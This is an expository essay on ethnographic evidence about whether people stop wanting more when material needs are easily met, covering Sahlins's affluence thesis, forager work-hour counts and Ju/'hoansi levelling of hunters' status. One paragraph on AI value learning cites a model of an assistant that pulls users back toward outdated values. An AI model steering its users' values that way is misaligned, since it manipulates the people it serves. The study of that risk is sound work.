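# Human wants and status when material needs are easily met: the ethnographic evidence

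## Wants, status and abundance: the terms and the kinds of evidence

Anthropologists, economists and historians have described groups whose members could feed, house and clothe themselves with little work. These include some hunter-gatherers, New Guinea gardeners who acquired a better axe or a better crop, chiefs and nobles who lived on other people's labour, and members of Native American tribes that pay each member a share of casino profits. Their histories provide evidence on whether people who can easily meet their material needs stop wanting more, want different things, or compete for rank.

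In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only where satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a hundred years, which he thought would be enough to satisfy absolute needs and leave people free for other purposes. Relative needs might never be satisfied, since they rise with the general standard of living. He expected a fifteen-hour week to be enough for most people, who would want even that much work mainly out of old habit.

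Keynes's forecast of income has roughly held in Britain and the United States, but full-time workers in both countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. They may do so because they want more goods, because they are keeping up with their neighbours' spending, or because rent and schooling leave them little choice, so the gap alone is limited evidence about human wants. Keynes had only thin evidence about life after scarcity, mostly his impression that the rich of his day had made poor use of their freedom. The ethnographic record covers a far wider range of people.

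### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, which together with what is available explains the choices she makes. A preference for tea over coffee, for example, explains why someone orders tea in a café that serves both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, whereas a desire can concern a single thing. A want is a desire for a particular thing or activity, such as a new winter coat. Observers in the field mostly record wants (for meat, blankets, a title) and have to work out the preferences behind them.

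Preferences also include more than tastes. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, a survey of how economic institutions shape what people value, defines them as reasons for behaviour, including moral commitments, habits, addictions and religious prohibitions. By this definition, a man who refuses pork because his religion forbids it acts on a preference, as does a man who dislikes the flavour. This broad definition is useful here because many of the wants that ethnographers describe involve obligation and honour.

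Abundance is a condition in which a group meets its own accepted material needs with little labour or expense. In a well-supplied city, for example, residents take what tap water they want for next to nothing, and hardly anyone boasts of having more of it. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who described foragers as the original affluent society, pointed out that a group can become affluent either by producing much or by desiring little. In *Stone Age Economics*, he described scarcity as a relation between means and ends, not a property of the tools themselves. A group can therefore live in abundance with few possessions, and can lose that abundance simply by coming to want more.

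Status is a person's standing relative to others in a group. In an office, both the colleague everyone consults about the accounts and the manager everyone is afraid to cross have status. Psychologists distinguish these cases. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* describes Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's scheme, in which dominance is influence gained through threat or fear, and prestige is influence that others freely grant to someone with superior skill or knowledge. What earns prestige varies from place to place. *The Big Man Mechanism* lists hunting, oratory, shamanic knowledge and combat among the usual grounds in small-scale societies, and quotes an early ethnographer of the Andaman Islands on the respect people there gave to generosity and an even temper. This variation complicates any claim that wants have changed, because a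 man who once sought renown by hunting and now seeks it by giving feasts wants different things, but his desire for renown may be the same.

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better of it than others, so not everyone can have it. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in the 1970s. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argues that no amount of economic growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people choose the smaller house. Offered four weeks of holiday where others get six, or two weeks where others get one, most choose the four weeks. Housing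 is therefore more positional than holidays, though Frank treats the difference as one of degree.

These are answers to imaginary choices, given by people in a market economy. Frank also cites actual spending. The median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that conventional theories predicted from incomes, and Frank attributes part of the excess to people keeping up with those just above them. He also argues that natural selection gave humans a concern for local rank, because those with relatively more got fed in famines. If so, rivalry over rank should appear in some form wherever food is plentiful, including among peoples who own almost nothing.

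### New circumstances, new knowledge, new preferences

Suppose a family that has eaten beans for years begins to eat meat every Sunday. Meat may have become cheaper, a parent may have got a raise, a doctor may have told them that their daughter was short of iron, or they may have come to feel that a proper Sunday includes a roast. A neighbour who saw only their shopping could not tell which of these was the reason, and an ethnographer who sees only what people do often has the same problem.

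The differences show up in what the family does later. A family that responded to the price will go back to beans when the price goes back up. A family that acted on the doctor's advice will stop if a second doctor finds the iron level normal, unless it has grown fond of the roast. A family whose preference has changed will give up other things to keep its roast, and will look for one when it is away from home. Bowles proposes essentially this test. Institutions change what people do by changing incentives and constraints, and he uses the term "endogenous preferences" only when they also change people's reasons for acting. The evidence for such a change is that the new preference explains behaviour in situations unlike the one in which people acquired it.

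Bowles thinks that this happens often. In his view, people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent, through exposure, imitation and the tasks they perform, with little deliberate choice. He cites an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which subjects worked on different kinds of tasks for less than four hours, and their attitudes shifted on matters unrelated to the tasks, including family life. He also borrows an example from the psychologist Leon Festinger, in which a factory worker is promoted to foreman and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen, because it is uncomfortable to give orders all day while holding his old beliefs. Bowles acknowledges that little of the evidence that economic institutions affect preferences would convince a confirmed sceptic.

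Sceptics who doubt that preferences change also have a strong case. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising are all compatible with unchanging preferences, once prices, incomes and information are examined closely enough. On this account, a woman who discards last year's coat wants distinction just as she did last year, but the old coat no longer provides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this approach will not explain every case, citing hormonal changes that alter behaviour and people's own experience of outgrowing what they loved as children. The dispute is hard to settle because a determined theorist can nearly always find some deeper want that did not change, but one can still ask how strained that explanation is in a particular case.

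Lorna Marshall's account of the !Kung of the Kalahari, who also call themselves Ju/'hoansi, shows how the ambiguity enters the ethnographic record. Marshall, whom Sahlins quotes, found that apart from food and water they had the things they needed or could make them. She predicted that contact with Europeans would bring new wants, and noted that the !Kung felt inferior when they stood unclothed among clothed strangers. One could equally say that contact gave them a new preference for clothes, or that they had always disliked being looked down on and only the strangers were new.

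The same ambiguity matters for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on that. Most such methods assume that the preferences they learn are static, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), so if easier lives change what people want, a system that learned their wants in harder times will keep serving the old ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the further danger that an assistant with an outdated picture of its users' values pulls users back towards those values.

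### How ethnographers get their evidence

Ethnography is the study of a group by someone who lives with it. The fieldworker typically stays a year or two, learns the language, joins a household, and takes part in daily and ceremonial life while taking notes. Howell (2018), in *Ethnography*, says the main reason for this method is that what people say they do is often very different from what they do, and only a long stay reveals the difference. This is useful for studying status. A host may say that he gives from pure generosity, and a fieldworker who is still there the next season can see whether he expects a return.

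Until the early twentieth century, the leading British and French scholars of "primitive" society worked at home from the reports of missionaries, traders and travellers. Franz Boas helped to change that in North America, partly through more than twenty years of research on the Kwakwaka'wakw of the Northwest Coast (he called them Kwakiutl), and Bronislaw Malinowski did so in Britain with his fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands. There is no such fieldwork on nobles, such as those at Versailles, or on chiefs of earlier centuries. The evidence for them consists of letters, memoirs, accounts and visitors' observations, which contain plenty about display but much less about ordinary days.

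Living with people also lets ethnographers keep more systematic records. At a wedding, funeral or feast, they can list who gave what to whom, then follow what comes back, sometimes years later. To learn about the time before their fieldwork, they collect genealogies and life histories and compare them with written sources; Oxford University Press' *Ethnography* includes all of these among the discipline's standard methods. Much of our knowledge of life before steel tools or a new crop comes from old people's memories. Memory has its own biases, and the people who recall past feasts and titles often owe their present rank to them.

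Hames and Paolisso's *Behavioral Observation* describes the two main ways to measure how many hours people spend on an activity. In a spot check, the researcher visits houses at random times and notes what each person is doing at that moment. In a focal follow, the researcher stays with one person and records the sequence of activities. Spot checks produce counts, which can be converted into time. If people are awake for 14 hours a day and are preparing food in 15% of the observations, they spend about 2.1 hours a day on it.

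If that figure came from 100 independent checks, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 1.1 to 3.1 hours; 1,000 checks would narrow it to about 1.8 to 2.4. Following one person at a time gives more detail but covers far fewer people, and people behave differently when they are being watched. Hames and Paolisso give the example of a parent who responds more patiently to a fussy infant. Asking people to recall their day avoids this problem, but recall becomes vaguer and less accurate the further back it goes. Effort can also change with the seasons. United Nations University guidance on time studies treated one to two weeks of data as ideal and advised repeating the exercise whenever the pattern of effort shifts during the year. Researchers must also decide whether food preparation counts as work, which in this example changes the total by two hours a day.

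Almost every people in the ethnographic record had dealt with traders, missionaries, soldiers or farmers before an anthropologist arrived. Sahlins notes that the hunters of eastern Canada whom Jesuits described in the early seventeenth century were already committed to the fur trade, and that European settlement had stripped other foragers of their game and pushed them onto poor land. He concluded that foragers' present condition understates what foraging could once provide. Contact can also make foraging look easier than it was, since a metal knife or a sack of traded grain saves labour. Archaeologists have found signs of contact between foragers and farming peoples in parts of the Kalahari going back many centuries, well before any European came. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Hunting and gathering* reports growing doubt about whether recent foragers are a reliable guide to the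 distant past. This matters less for a study of wants, because a group's wants are worth recording even if it has had contact with outsiders. But when cheap goods, a colonial government and a new source of leisure arrive within a generation, it is very hard to credit any change in wants to the leisure alone.

Observers interpret what they see through their own expectations. Sahlins recounts how Captain Sturt, an explorer in Australia, saw Aboriginal people gathering large quantities of mimosa gum and concluded that they were starving. Another explorer, Sir George Grey, knew that the gum was a favourite food and that its season allowed large numbers of people to camp together. Sahlins had a thesis of his own, and said openly that he was writing polemically against the received view of foragers as poor. Later critics of anthropology argued that all fieldwork is personal, with findings coloured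 by the fieldworker's training and temperament, and that the discipline had served as an extension of colonial rule. Howell agrees that fieldwork is personal but disputes the picture of the fieldworker as a powerful outsider, since most fieldworkers depend on their hosts for nearly everything. She adds that the people anthropologists study increasingly take part in the research, which gives them a better chance of correcting mistakes like Sturt's.

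## How many hours foragers worked: the Ju/'hoansi, Arnhem Land and later counts

At the 1966 conference "Man the Hunter", Sahlins called hunting and gathering peoples the original affluent society, at a time when most textbooks described them as toiling all day for barely enough to eat. He expanded the remark into the essay that opens *Stone Age Economics* (1972), where he held that foragers fed themselves with little work, and that they worked so little because they wanted so little. Researchers have since counted working hours in dozens of societies, which tests the claim about work fairly well, but the claim about wants is much harder to test by counting.

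### Sahlins's argument

Sahlins defined an affluent society as one whose people can easily satisfy all their material wants. Market societies try to achieve this by producing more, but in his view they never succeed, because every purchase means going without something else. Foragers took what he called the Zen road of wanting little, and lived in plenty at a low standard of living. He did not consider this self-denial, because he thought foragers had never built institutions around the urge to acquire things and so had no greed to suppress.

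From reports on foragers living on poor land, Marshall Sahlins estimated that adults spent three to five hours a day on food, or 21 to 35 hours a week. They often worked one day and rested the next, and they slept a good deal during the day. They also seemed to leave food uncollected, and some had turned down farming. The Hadza of Tanzania lived among farmers but for a long time refused to take up farming themselves, mainly because it looked like too much work.

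Sahlins emphasized that many foraging peoples feasted on whatever they had and stored almost nothing, a habit Europeans blamed on improvidence. The Jesuit Paul Le Jeune, who travelled with the Montagnais of eastern Canada in the seventeenth century, urged his hosts to keep some of their beaver for later. They laughed and told him that they would feast the next day on what they caught then. Sahlins took this as a sign that they were confident of finding food, although Le Jeune added that they more often caught nothing.

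Later writers often overstate Sahlins's claim. For example, the fullest critique of his thesis, anthropologist David Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), puts Sahlins's figure at fifteen to twenty hours a week.

### The Arnhem Land camps

Sahlins relied mainly on two studies. In 1948 Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur observed four groups of Aboriginal foragers in Arnhem Land, on the north coast of Australia. Most of the useful figures come from two of the groups. At Fish Creek, an inland camp of six men and three women, they logged activities for fourteen days. At Hemple Bay, a coastal camp of four men, four women and five children, they did so for seven. They counted time spent hunting, gathering, preparing food and repairing weapons. At Fish Creek, men spent 3 hours 44 minutes a day on these tasks and women 3 hours 50 minutes. At Hemple Bay, men spent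 5 hours 9 minutes and women 5 hours 7 minutes.

People in both camps seemed not to find the work hard. They napped after lunch, often for an hour or more, and the observers' journal mentions a hunter being utterly exhausted only once. One man at Fish Creek, Wilira, did not hunt with the others. He mended spears, made pipes, and spent most of his time talking, eating and sleeping. Food in both camps came to a little over 2,100 calories per person per day, slightly more than American guidelines recommended. McArthur thought any of the groups could have brought in more on any day, and suggested that people perhaps judged how much would be enough and stopped when they had it. Sahlins drew heavily on that remark for his claim about wants.

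The researchers picked up the nine Fish Creek adults at a mission station, where flour, rice and sugar were part of the normal diet, and persuaded them to live off the land for the study. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of bush food that they walked to the settlement of Oenpelli to buy flour and rice, and the researchers apparently had to talk them out of eating it. The Australian anthropologist Jon Altman pointed out that nobody at Fish Creek had children to feed, and that little can be learned from two weeks about a year that might include floods or drought. He thought affluence in Arnhem Land was more a modern condition than an original one.

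Sahlins also had reservations, noting that metal tools and a smaller population had made foraging easier than it once was, but that the foragers were probably less skilled than their ancestors. He trusted the figures only as far as other accounts supported them. For a study of wants, the walk to Oenpelli is probably better evidence than the timings, because men who had enough to eat went out of their way for food they liked better.

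### Lee's diary at Dobe

The other study was Richard Lee's, among the Ju/'hoansi of Dobe, in Botswana. In *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*, Lee (2016) recalls that the morning after he arrived, his neighbours told him they were hungry, there was no food in camp, and he should drive them to a good grove of mongongo trees. The grove was about ten miles away. In two hours of picking, each woman collected nuts containing about 23,000 calories, enough to feed one person for ten days, and each man collected about half as much. Driving saved them about six hours of walking, and Lee wondered whether the haul was a fluke.

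Richard Lee kept a diary of a Ju/'hoansi camp for four weeks from 6 July 1964. At sunrise and sunset he checked what each person was doing that day, and he weighed samples of the plant food that the women carried home. On an average night there were 31 people to feed. Adults went out for food on 2.4 days a week, with a low of 1.9 days in the third week and a high of 3.2 in the fourth. Men went out more often than women, 2.7 days a week against 2.1, though women brought in 55% of the food. Seven men hunted for a combined 78 days and killed 18 animals. The camp had about 2,355 calories per person per day. Patricia Draper's later work at seven camps seventy miles to the south gave almost the same average, 2.3 days a week, with a range of 1.2 to 3.5.

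When days worked are converted into hours, the result depends on the assumed length of a working day. Lee's usual figure of 20 hours a week implies a working day of a little over eight hours. Sahlins took a day's work at Dobe to be about six hours and got 15 hours a week from the same diary. According to Kaplan, Lee noted when people left camp and when they came back, so his record measures time away from camp, including any rests.

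The diary also covers only one month. Lee described July as neither the best nor the worst time of year, and Sahlins pointed out that the fieldwork took place during a severe drought, so an ordinary July may have been easier. But the hungry season runs from August to October, and the diary stops on 2 August. In his 1965 doctoral dissertation, which Kaplan quotes, Lee wrote that in the three lean months the life of the San (a general name for the Kalahari's foraging peoples) came close to the precarious existence that outsiders associated with foraging. The evidence for a short working week at Dobe in winter is good, and Draper's camps make it unlikely that Lee had found an unusually lucky group, but the evidence is weak for October.

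### What counts as work

Lee's figure of 20 hours a week covers only finding food and bringing it home. It leaves out cracking the nuts, which took each person about an hour a day, and the other work needed before people could eat or sleep. When Lee added those tasks, the total more than doubled.

| Hours per week at Dobe | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 |
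| Housework | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 |

Housework here means preparing food, butchering, fetching water and firewood, washing utensils and cleaning the living space. Lee's list does not include childcare, which may be why women appear to work less than men. In studies that count childcare as work, women usually do at least as much as men.

Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell found that the Alyawarra, foragers of central Australia whose country and tools resembled those of the Kalahari, spent two to five times as long on subsistence as published figures gave for the Ju/'hoansi. Their paper *Affluent hunters?* (1981) attributes the gap to how researchers counted work, not to anything special about the Alyawarra. Hawkes and O'Connell had included the time spent processing food, and Lee's headline figure for the Ju/'hoansi had not.

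Lee replied that anyone who adds housework to the foragers' week must add it to everyone else's. Economists leave housework out of the 40-hour week, and studies of North American wage-earners found that they could spend up to 40 hours a week on housework and shopping on top of their jobs. His point about method is fair, although he chose the top of the range, which applies especially to people with many children. When housework is counted for both groups, the Ju/'hoansi still work fewer hours, but by a smaller margin than the contrast between 20 hours and 40 suggests.

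Kaplan thinks the problem is more basic, because the distinction between work and leisure comes from societies with paid jobs. If work means getting food, most people in industrial countries do no work. If lunch with a client counts as work, then perhaps so does walking to a neighbouring camp to keep up a tie with a relative who may feed you next year. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who studied gift exchange among the Ju/'hoansi, estimated that adding the time they spent on social relations could raise their working week from 14 hours to 40. Nobody has a neutral way to decide whether to add it, because a visit can be both a pleasure and a way to secure future help, and a count of hours must class it as work or leisure.

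### Hunger and early death

Sahlins's definition of affluence requires that people's wants be satisfied, so it matters whether foragers got enough to eat, however long they spent getting it. Lee thought the Dobe diet was good and that his neighbours had been shrewd to tell him they were hungry. In October the food near the camp was poor, and it was easier to reach better food further off by truck than by walking in the heat. Other fieldworkers took such complaints more seriously. Lorna Marshall said at the 1966 conference that the Ju/'hoansi she knew were very thin and constantly anxious about food. Melvin Konner and Marjorie Shostak found that adults felt frustration and anger when they remembered going without things, including food.

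The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the Ju/'hoansi, reported that people had plenty of leisure in camp even in the worst season and complained of hunger all year round. She thought that hunger probably contributed to many deaths from infections and parasites, although people rarely starved outright. The medical researchers Stewart Truswell and John Hansen suspected that a chronic or seasonal shortage of calories helped explain why the San were so short. Lee answered that Western standards of height and fatness did not suit the San, but he conceded that children raised at cattle posts on milk and grain grew taller.

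The food supply could also fail. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the mongongo crop in one part of the region, and heavy rain scattered the game. Another crop failed in 1979, and by that September drought was so severe that the government had to provide food relief. Konner thought it strange to call a society affluent when half its children died and life expectancy at birth was about thirty years.

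The deaths do not show that Lee miscounted the hours. Infections caused most child deaths in farming societies too before the twentieth century, and foragers could not have prevented most of theirs by gathering for longer. The hunger is a more serious objection to the thesis, because Howell describes people who had time to spare and still complained that they were hungry. That account fits Lee's figures but contradicts Sahlins's reading of them.

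Many specialists still accepted the core of the thesis. Nurit Bird-David (1992), in *Beyond "The Original Affluent Society"*, judged that the argument held once she had updated and reconceptualised it. Alan Barnard and the Hadza specialist James Woodburn wrote in 1988 that its central claim had stood up well to twenty years of research. Elizabeth Cashdan called the original claim an overstatement in 1989, but thought it still true that many foragers worked intermittently and had abundant leisure and excellent nutrition. These writers mostly defend the claim that foragers worked short, irregular weeks.

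Kaplan suspects that the thesis survived partly because it suited the mood of anthropology in the 1960s, when many scholars wanted a rebuke to industrial society. That may well explain its popularity, but the thesis could still be right about the hours, and it took larger samples to settle whether it was.

### The Agta of the Philippines

Comparisons between foragers and farmers usually mix the effect of farming with every other difference between two peoples. Mark Dyble and his team avoided some of this by studying one people, the Agta of northern Luzon. Some Agta camps live almost wholly by fishing, hunting and gathering, while others also work on rice farms. The team recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing, four times a day in daylight (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, 2019). They made 10,706 observations,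 mostly in camps small enough for an observer to see nearly everyone from a central place.

Adults spent 29% of daylight time working outside the camp, 24% on chores, 12% on direct childcare and 35% at leisure. The University of Cambridge converts this to about 24 hours a week out of camp, 20 of chores and 30 of leisure. Childcare adds roughly ten hours. Counting chores and childcare as work, men and women each worked about 55 hours a week, but men spent 41% of daylight time out of camp and women 17%.

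Farming came with longer hours. In some camps, people left camp only to forage, while in others wage labour, farm work and collecting goods for sale took up as much as 80% of the time they spent working outside camp. The more non-foraging work a camp did, the more time its adults spent out of camp and the less leisure they had. The university estimates that people worked about 30 hours a week in mainly farming camps and 20 in foraging camps. Nearly all of the lost leisure was women's. Women in the camps most involved in farming had half as much leisure as women in the camps that only foraged, while the drop for men was too small to distinguish from chance.

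The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten camps. The fall in leisure from a camp that only forages to one that does no foraging is estimated at between 2 and 35 percentage points of daylight time. The Agta also sell or trade about half their meat and fish by weight, mainly for rice, and a kilogram of fish buys rice with about three and a half times as many calories. Part of their leisure therefore depends on their farming neighbours.

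It is also unclear from the data whether people take up farm work because they want more than others do. Few Agta own rice fields, so most of the "farmers" in the study are labourers on other people's land. Dyble and colleagues attribute the differences between camps largely to how near the farms are and how interested people are in the work. People who live beside a farm may work longer weeks because the work is available, even if their wants are the same as anyone else's. People who are more interested in the work may already want more rice, cigarettes or household goods.

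### Eight societies and fourteen countries

*Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich 2019) draws on time records that a group of anthropologists collected between 1972 and 1987. It uses the eight societies in which researchers had made spot checks on a representative sample of people, with 45,019 observations of 863 adults. They included herders in Kenya, farmers in Indonesia, several Amazonian peoples who both garden and forage, and the Efe of the Ituri Forest in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, who came closest to living by foraging alone. Work meant producing and preparing food, housework, making things, childcare, learning, and anything done for sale or wages.

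The authors then asked whether people who did more of their work for the market also worked longer. In simplified form, their model is

hours = a + b × (commercial share of work) + c × age,

where *a* is the weekly work of a person of average age who does nothing commercial and *b* is the number of hours that go with a shift to wholly commercial work. Each society has its own *a*, *b* and *c*, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so a society with few observations borrows some strength from the others.

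Men who did no commercial work put in about 45 hours a week, and those whose work was entirely commercial put in 10 to 15 hours more, depending on whether learning counted as commercial. Women who did no commercial work put in about 53 hours, and this hardly changed as their work became more commercial. The pattern was much the same when national surveys from fourteen industrialised countries were added. Men's hours rose from about 46 to about 56 or 57 a week, an increase of some 500 hours a year, while women's stayed near 54 a week.

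Men in market economies did work longer, as Sahlins supposed. But even the least commercial people in the sample worked far more than his three to five hours a day once all the work needed to maintain a household is counted. The Efe worked the second least of any group, which is consistent with the idea that foragers work less, though a single foraging society cannot establish it.

Almost nobody in these societies reached the fully commercial end of the scale, so the estimate for that end is based on a few people. The observers also did not record activity at night, but even a generous allowance for night work would account for only about four hours a week, much less than the difference between men at the two ends of the scale.

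Bhui and colleagues take no position on why commercial work goes with longer hours. People may work more because an hour's work now buys something they could not get before, even if their preferences have not changed. Markets may also create new desires, as Sahlins believed. Bhui and colleagues cite experiments in which foragers with more market contact were more reluctant to part with things they owned, which would fit the second explanation. Bhui also suggested to MIT Sloan that men in physically demanding work may put in fewer hours because the work wears them out.

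### Measuring effort as well as time

Sahlins had said that foragers' work was light as well as short. To test this, Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues used portable devices to measure the energy that Tsimane gardeners in Bolivia and Hadza foragers used while they worked. They combined these readings with records of how people spent their time and how much food they brought in, and compared the results with data on wild chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.

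The apes spent seven to eight hours a day getting food and eating it. Humans spent much less time but worked much harder. Hadza men burned about 700 calories a day above their resting rate on subsistence and Hadza women about 470, while male apes burned about 150 to 290. Digging, chopping, climbing and long walks accounted for much of the difference. Humans seem to gain free time by working more intensely. The comparison also supports Sahlins's rhythm of a day on and a day off because, according to the study, humans are the only primates that can take a day off from finding food, since others share theirs.

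In *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (2021), Kraft and colleagues also assembled published figures for 14 foraging peoples and 22 that garden as well as forage. The foragers averaged 4.5 hours a day on subsistence and the gardeners 4.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Averages for individual foraging peoples ranged from 2.6 to 7 hours. A table published with the paper lists the figures by sex and records which tasks each researcher counted. A selection follows, in hours per day.

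| People | Men | Women | Counted besides getting food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 7.5 | 6.5 | Processing food, making tools |
| Ju/'hoansi (!Kung), Botswana | 5.3 | 5.0 | Processing food, eating, firewood, water |
| Hadza, Tanzania (earlier count) | 4.7 | 5.1 | Processing food |
| Hadza, Tanzania (later count) | 6.2 | 5.4 | Processing food |
| G/wi, Botswana | 6.3 | 2.9 | Nothing |
| Efe, Democratic Republic of Congo | 2.7 | 4.2 | Processing food |
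| Hiwi, Venezuela | 1.6 | 4.2 | Processing food |

Sahlins took one of his most quoted figures, that the Hadza spent less than two hours a day obtaining food, from Woodburn, who called it a very rough approximation. Later observers who included food processing found more than twice that. Working time also varied widely between groups. Aché men in the forests of Paraguay worked more than four times as long as Hiwi men in Venezuela, so a single figure for foragers in general hides large differences.

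Kraft and colleagues conclude that farming does not necessarily mean longer hours. This can be reconciled with the Agta study, because the gardeners in Kraft's sample mostly cleared their own plots and got about three times as many calories per hour of work as foragers did, whereas the Agta worked in irrigated rice fields that belonged to others. Whether people work more or less after taking up farming depends on the crop, the land and who owns it.

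### Hours as evidence of wants

Sahlins inferred from foragers' leisure that they wanted little, but he had no direct evidence of this. Kaplan's best objection is that people can stop working for reasons other than having enough. The G/wi of the central Kalahari rested in the shade from about ten in the morning until four in the afternoon, when the sand could reach 72°C. In early summer they all lost weight and complained of persistent hunger and thirst. After the winds of 1974 ruined the nut crop, the Ju/'hoansi whom Wiessner knew worked less because they thought nothing was left worth hunting or gathering, and they passed the time chatting and mending tools. Other foragers may have worked less because they would have had to share anything extra they brought home.

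Konner gives the example of a woman who has eaten little but mongongo nuts for a week. She turns down another ten-mile walk in the heat with a child on her back, and goes hungry that day. She works a short week even though she wants more food, because she wants even more to avoid the walk. Any worker stops when another hour isn't worth the effort, and she may reach that point early because she wants little, because another hour would bring in little, or because it would be miserable.

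A change in how much food an hour of work brings in can help to separate these explanations. People aiming at a fixed amount of food should work less when food becomes easier to get, because they reach their target sooner. People weighing time and effort against returns may work just as long, or longer, and take home more. In *How much is enough?* (1985), Hawkes, O'Connell and two colleagues drew predictions of the second kind from a model of efficient foraging. They report that data from the Aché and other groups generally fit these predictions and generally went against those based on the idea that hunters have limited needs. Hawkes adds that what people count as a need varies greatly, even among hunters.

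Kraft's figures support the same conclusion. Gardeners got about three times as much food for an hour's work as foragers did, yet they worked about as long and produced nearly two and a half times as many calories. If they had wanted only as much food as foragers, they could have worked about a third as long. The comparison is loose because it is between different peoples, few of whom have figures for both food and hours. The gardeners also tended to have more children to feed, so each adult may have wanted no more for themselves than foragers did. Still, the comparison gives little support to the view that people on a subsistence diet respond to better returns by resting more.

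Evidence of what foragers wanted comes from times when they had a choice. In 1980 the mongongo trees at Dobe bore well, but people barely touched the nuts because they preferred maize meal. Woodburn found that the Hadza also much preferred porridge to their own roots and berries. In a comment on Bird-David's article, Altman asked why foragers in contemporary Australia had an apparently insatiable demand for rifles, vehicles and video recorders if foraging peoples had limited wants. A defender of Sahlins could answer that these wants were new and created by the market. But the evidence would also fit people who had always liked good food and labour-saving tools and had never before had the chance to get them.

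The Murngin, foragers of eastern Arnhem Land, are the most awkward case for Sahlins's thesis, and he recorded it himself. Nothing suggested that they found food harder to get than other hunters did, yet the anthropologist Donald Thomson was struck by how hard they worked and saw idleness only in the very young. They put their effort into an elaborate cycle of ceremonial exchange, which brought prestige to skilled craftsmen and traders. Sahlins wondered whether other foragers had once had such cycles and lost them in the first years of colonial rule, before any ethnographer arrived. If so, the leisure that later observers admired existed partly because people had lost the things they used to work for.

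## Why foragers owned little: the Hadza, the Ju/'hoansi and the Hudson Bay Cree

Foragers' few possessions are as hard to interpret as their short working hours. A Hadza man in northern Tanzania owns a bow, some arrows, a knife and the clothes he wears. He may want nothing else, as Sahlins supposed, or he may want more and have no way to keep it. One way to find out is to look at how foragers come to own so little and what they do when the usual limits on possessions are removed.

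### Moving camp, demanding shares and mocking hunters

The most obvious limit on what foragers own is weight. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, report that Hadza camps average about 30 people and move every four to six weeks, once the food nearby runs low. A family has to carry everything it owns, so a second cooking pot, though useful in camp, becomes a burden when the camp moves. Moving also limits the power people have over each other. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, a comparison of published accounts of four African forager groups, note that anyone bullied by a campmate can go and live somewhere else.

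Between moves, demand sharing limits what a person can keep. Suppose a Hadza man gets a second knife and a neighbour who has none asks him for it. If he refuses, she asks again the next day, others join in, and people call him stingy where he can hear it. He has little reason to hold out, because a second knife is worth less to him than a first knife is to her. Similarly, a family cannot eat a whole antelope before it spoils, so it has little reason to quarrel over the last twenty kilos. Some anthropologists call this tolerated theft. Apicella and colleagues compare the result to a tax of nearly 100%, under which even a man who wants two knives gains little by getting a second one.

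Lee (1969), in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, describes how his Ju/'hoansi neighbours came to see him as a miser. He kept a two-month stock of tinned food while they rarely had a day's supply, and he would not share it because he had come to study how they fed themselves. To thank them for a year's help, he decided to give them an ox for the Christmas feast at the /Xai/xai waterhole. He paid £20 for the biggest he could find, which weighed about 1,200 pounds. He estimated it would provide at least four pounds of meat for each of the 150 guests.

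Over the next ten days, one visitor after another told Lee that the ox was worthless. Ben!a, a woman of sixty, called it a bag of bones and asked whether he expected people to eat the horns. A Tswana cattle owner said it was thin to the point of death. An old man who had once killed someone with a spear warned that the guests would fight over so little meat. Lee looked for a second cow without success and thought of spending Christmas alone in the bush. On Christmas morning the first cuts exposed about two inches of solid fat. The man with the knife kept insisting that the animal was a wreck, and then everybody rolled on the ground laughing. They ate and danced for two days and nights.

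When Lee asked about the joke, people told him that they treated every hunter this way. A man who has killed something big must sit down in silence until someone asks what he saw, and then say that he saw nothing, or just a tiny animal. The next morning he leads a few others to the carcass, and they complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. He has to agree, and suggest leaving most of it for the hyenas. Then they cut it up and carry the meat home for everyone to eat.

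Tomazo, a fine hunter himself, explained to Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. That is why they call his meat worthless. "We cool his heart and make him gentle", Tomazo said. Lee realised that he had been an obvious target, because he was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes cut people off for not cooperating with him.

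Tomazo assumed that a successful hunter would want to rank above his neighbours unless they stopped him, so his explanation counts against the idea that the Ju/'hoansi had no interest in rank. They also cared about food. Tomazo told Lee that they loved meat and loved fat even more, and Lee had seen the owners of a kill spend up to two hours arranging the piles of meat while the recipients watched. The mockery did not reduce the supply of meat, but it denied the hunter the standing he might have gained from it.

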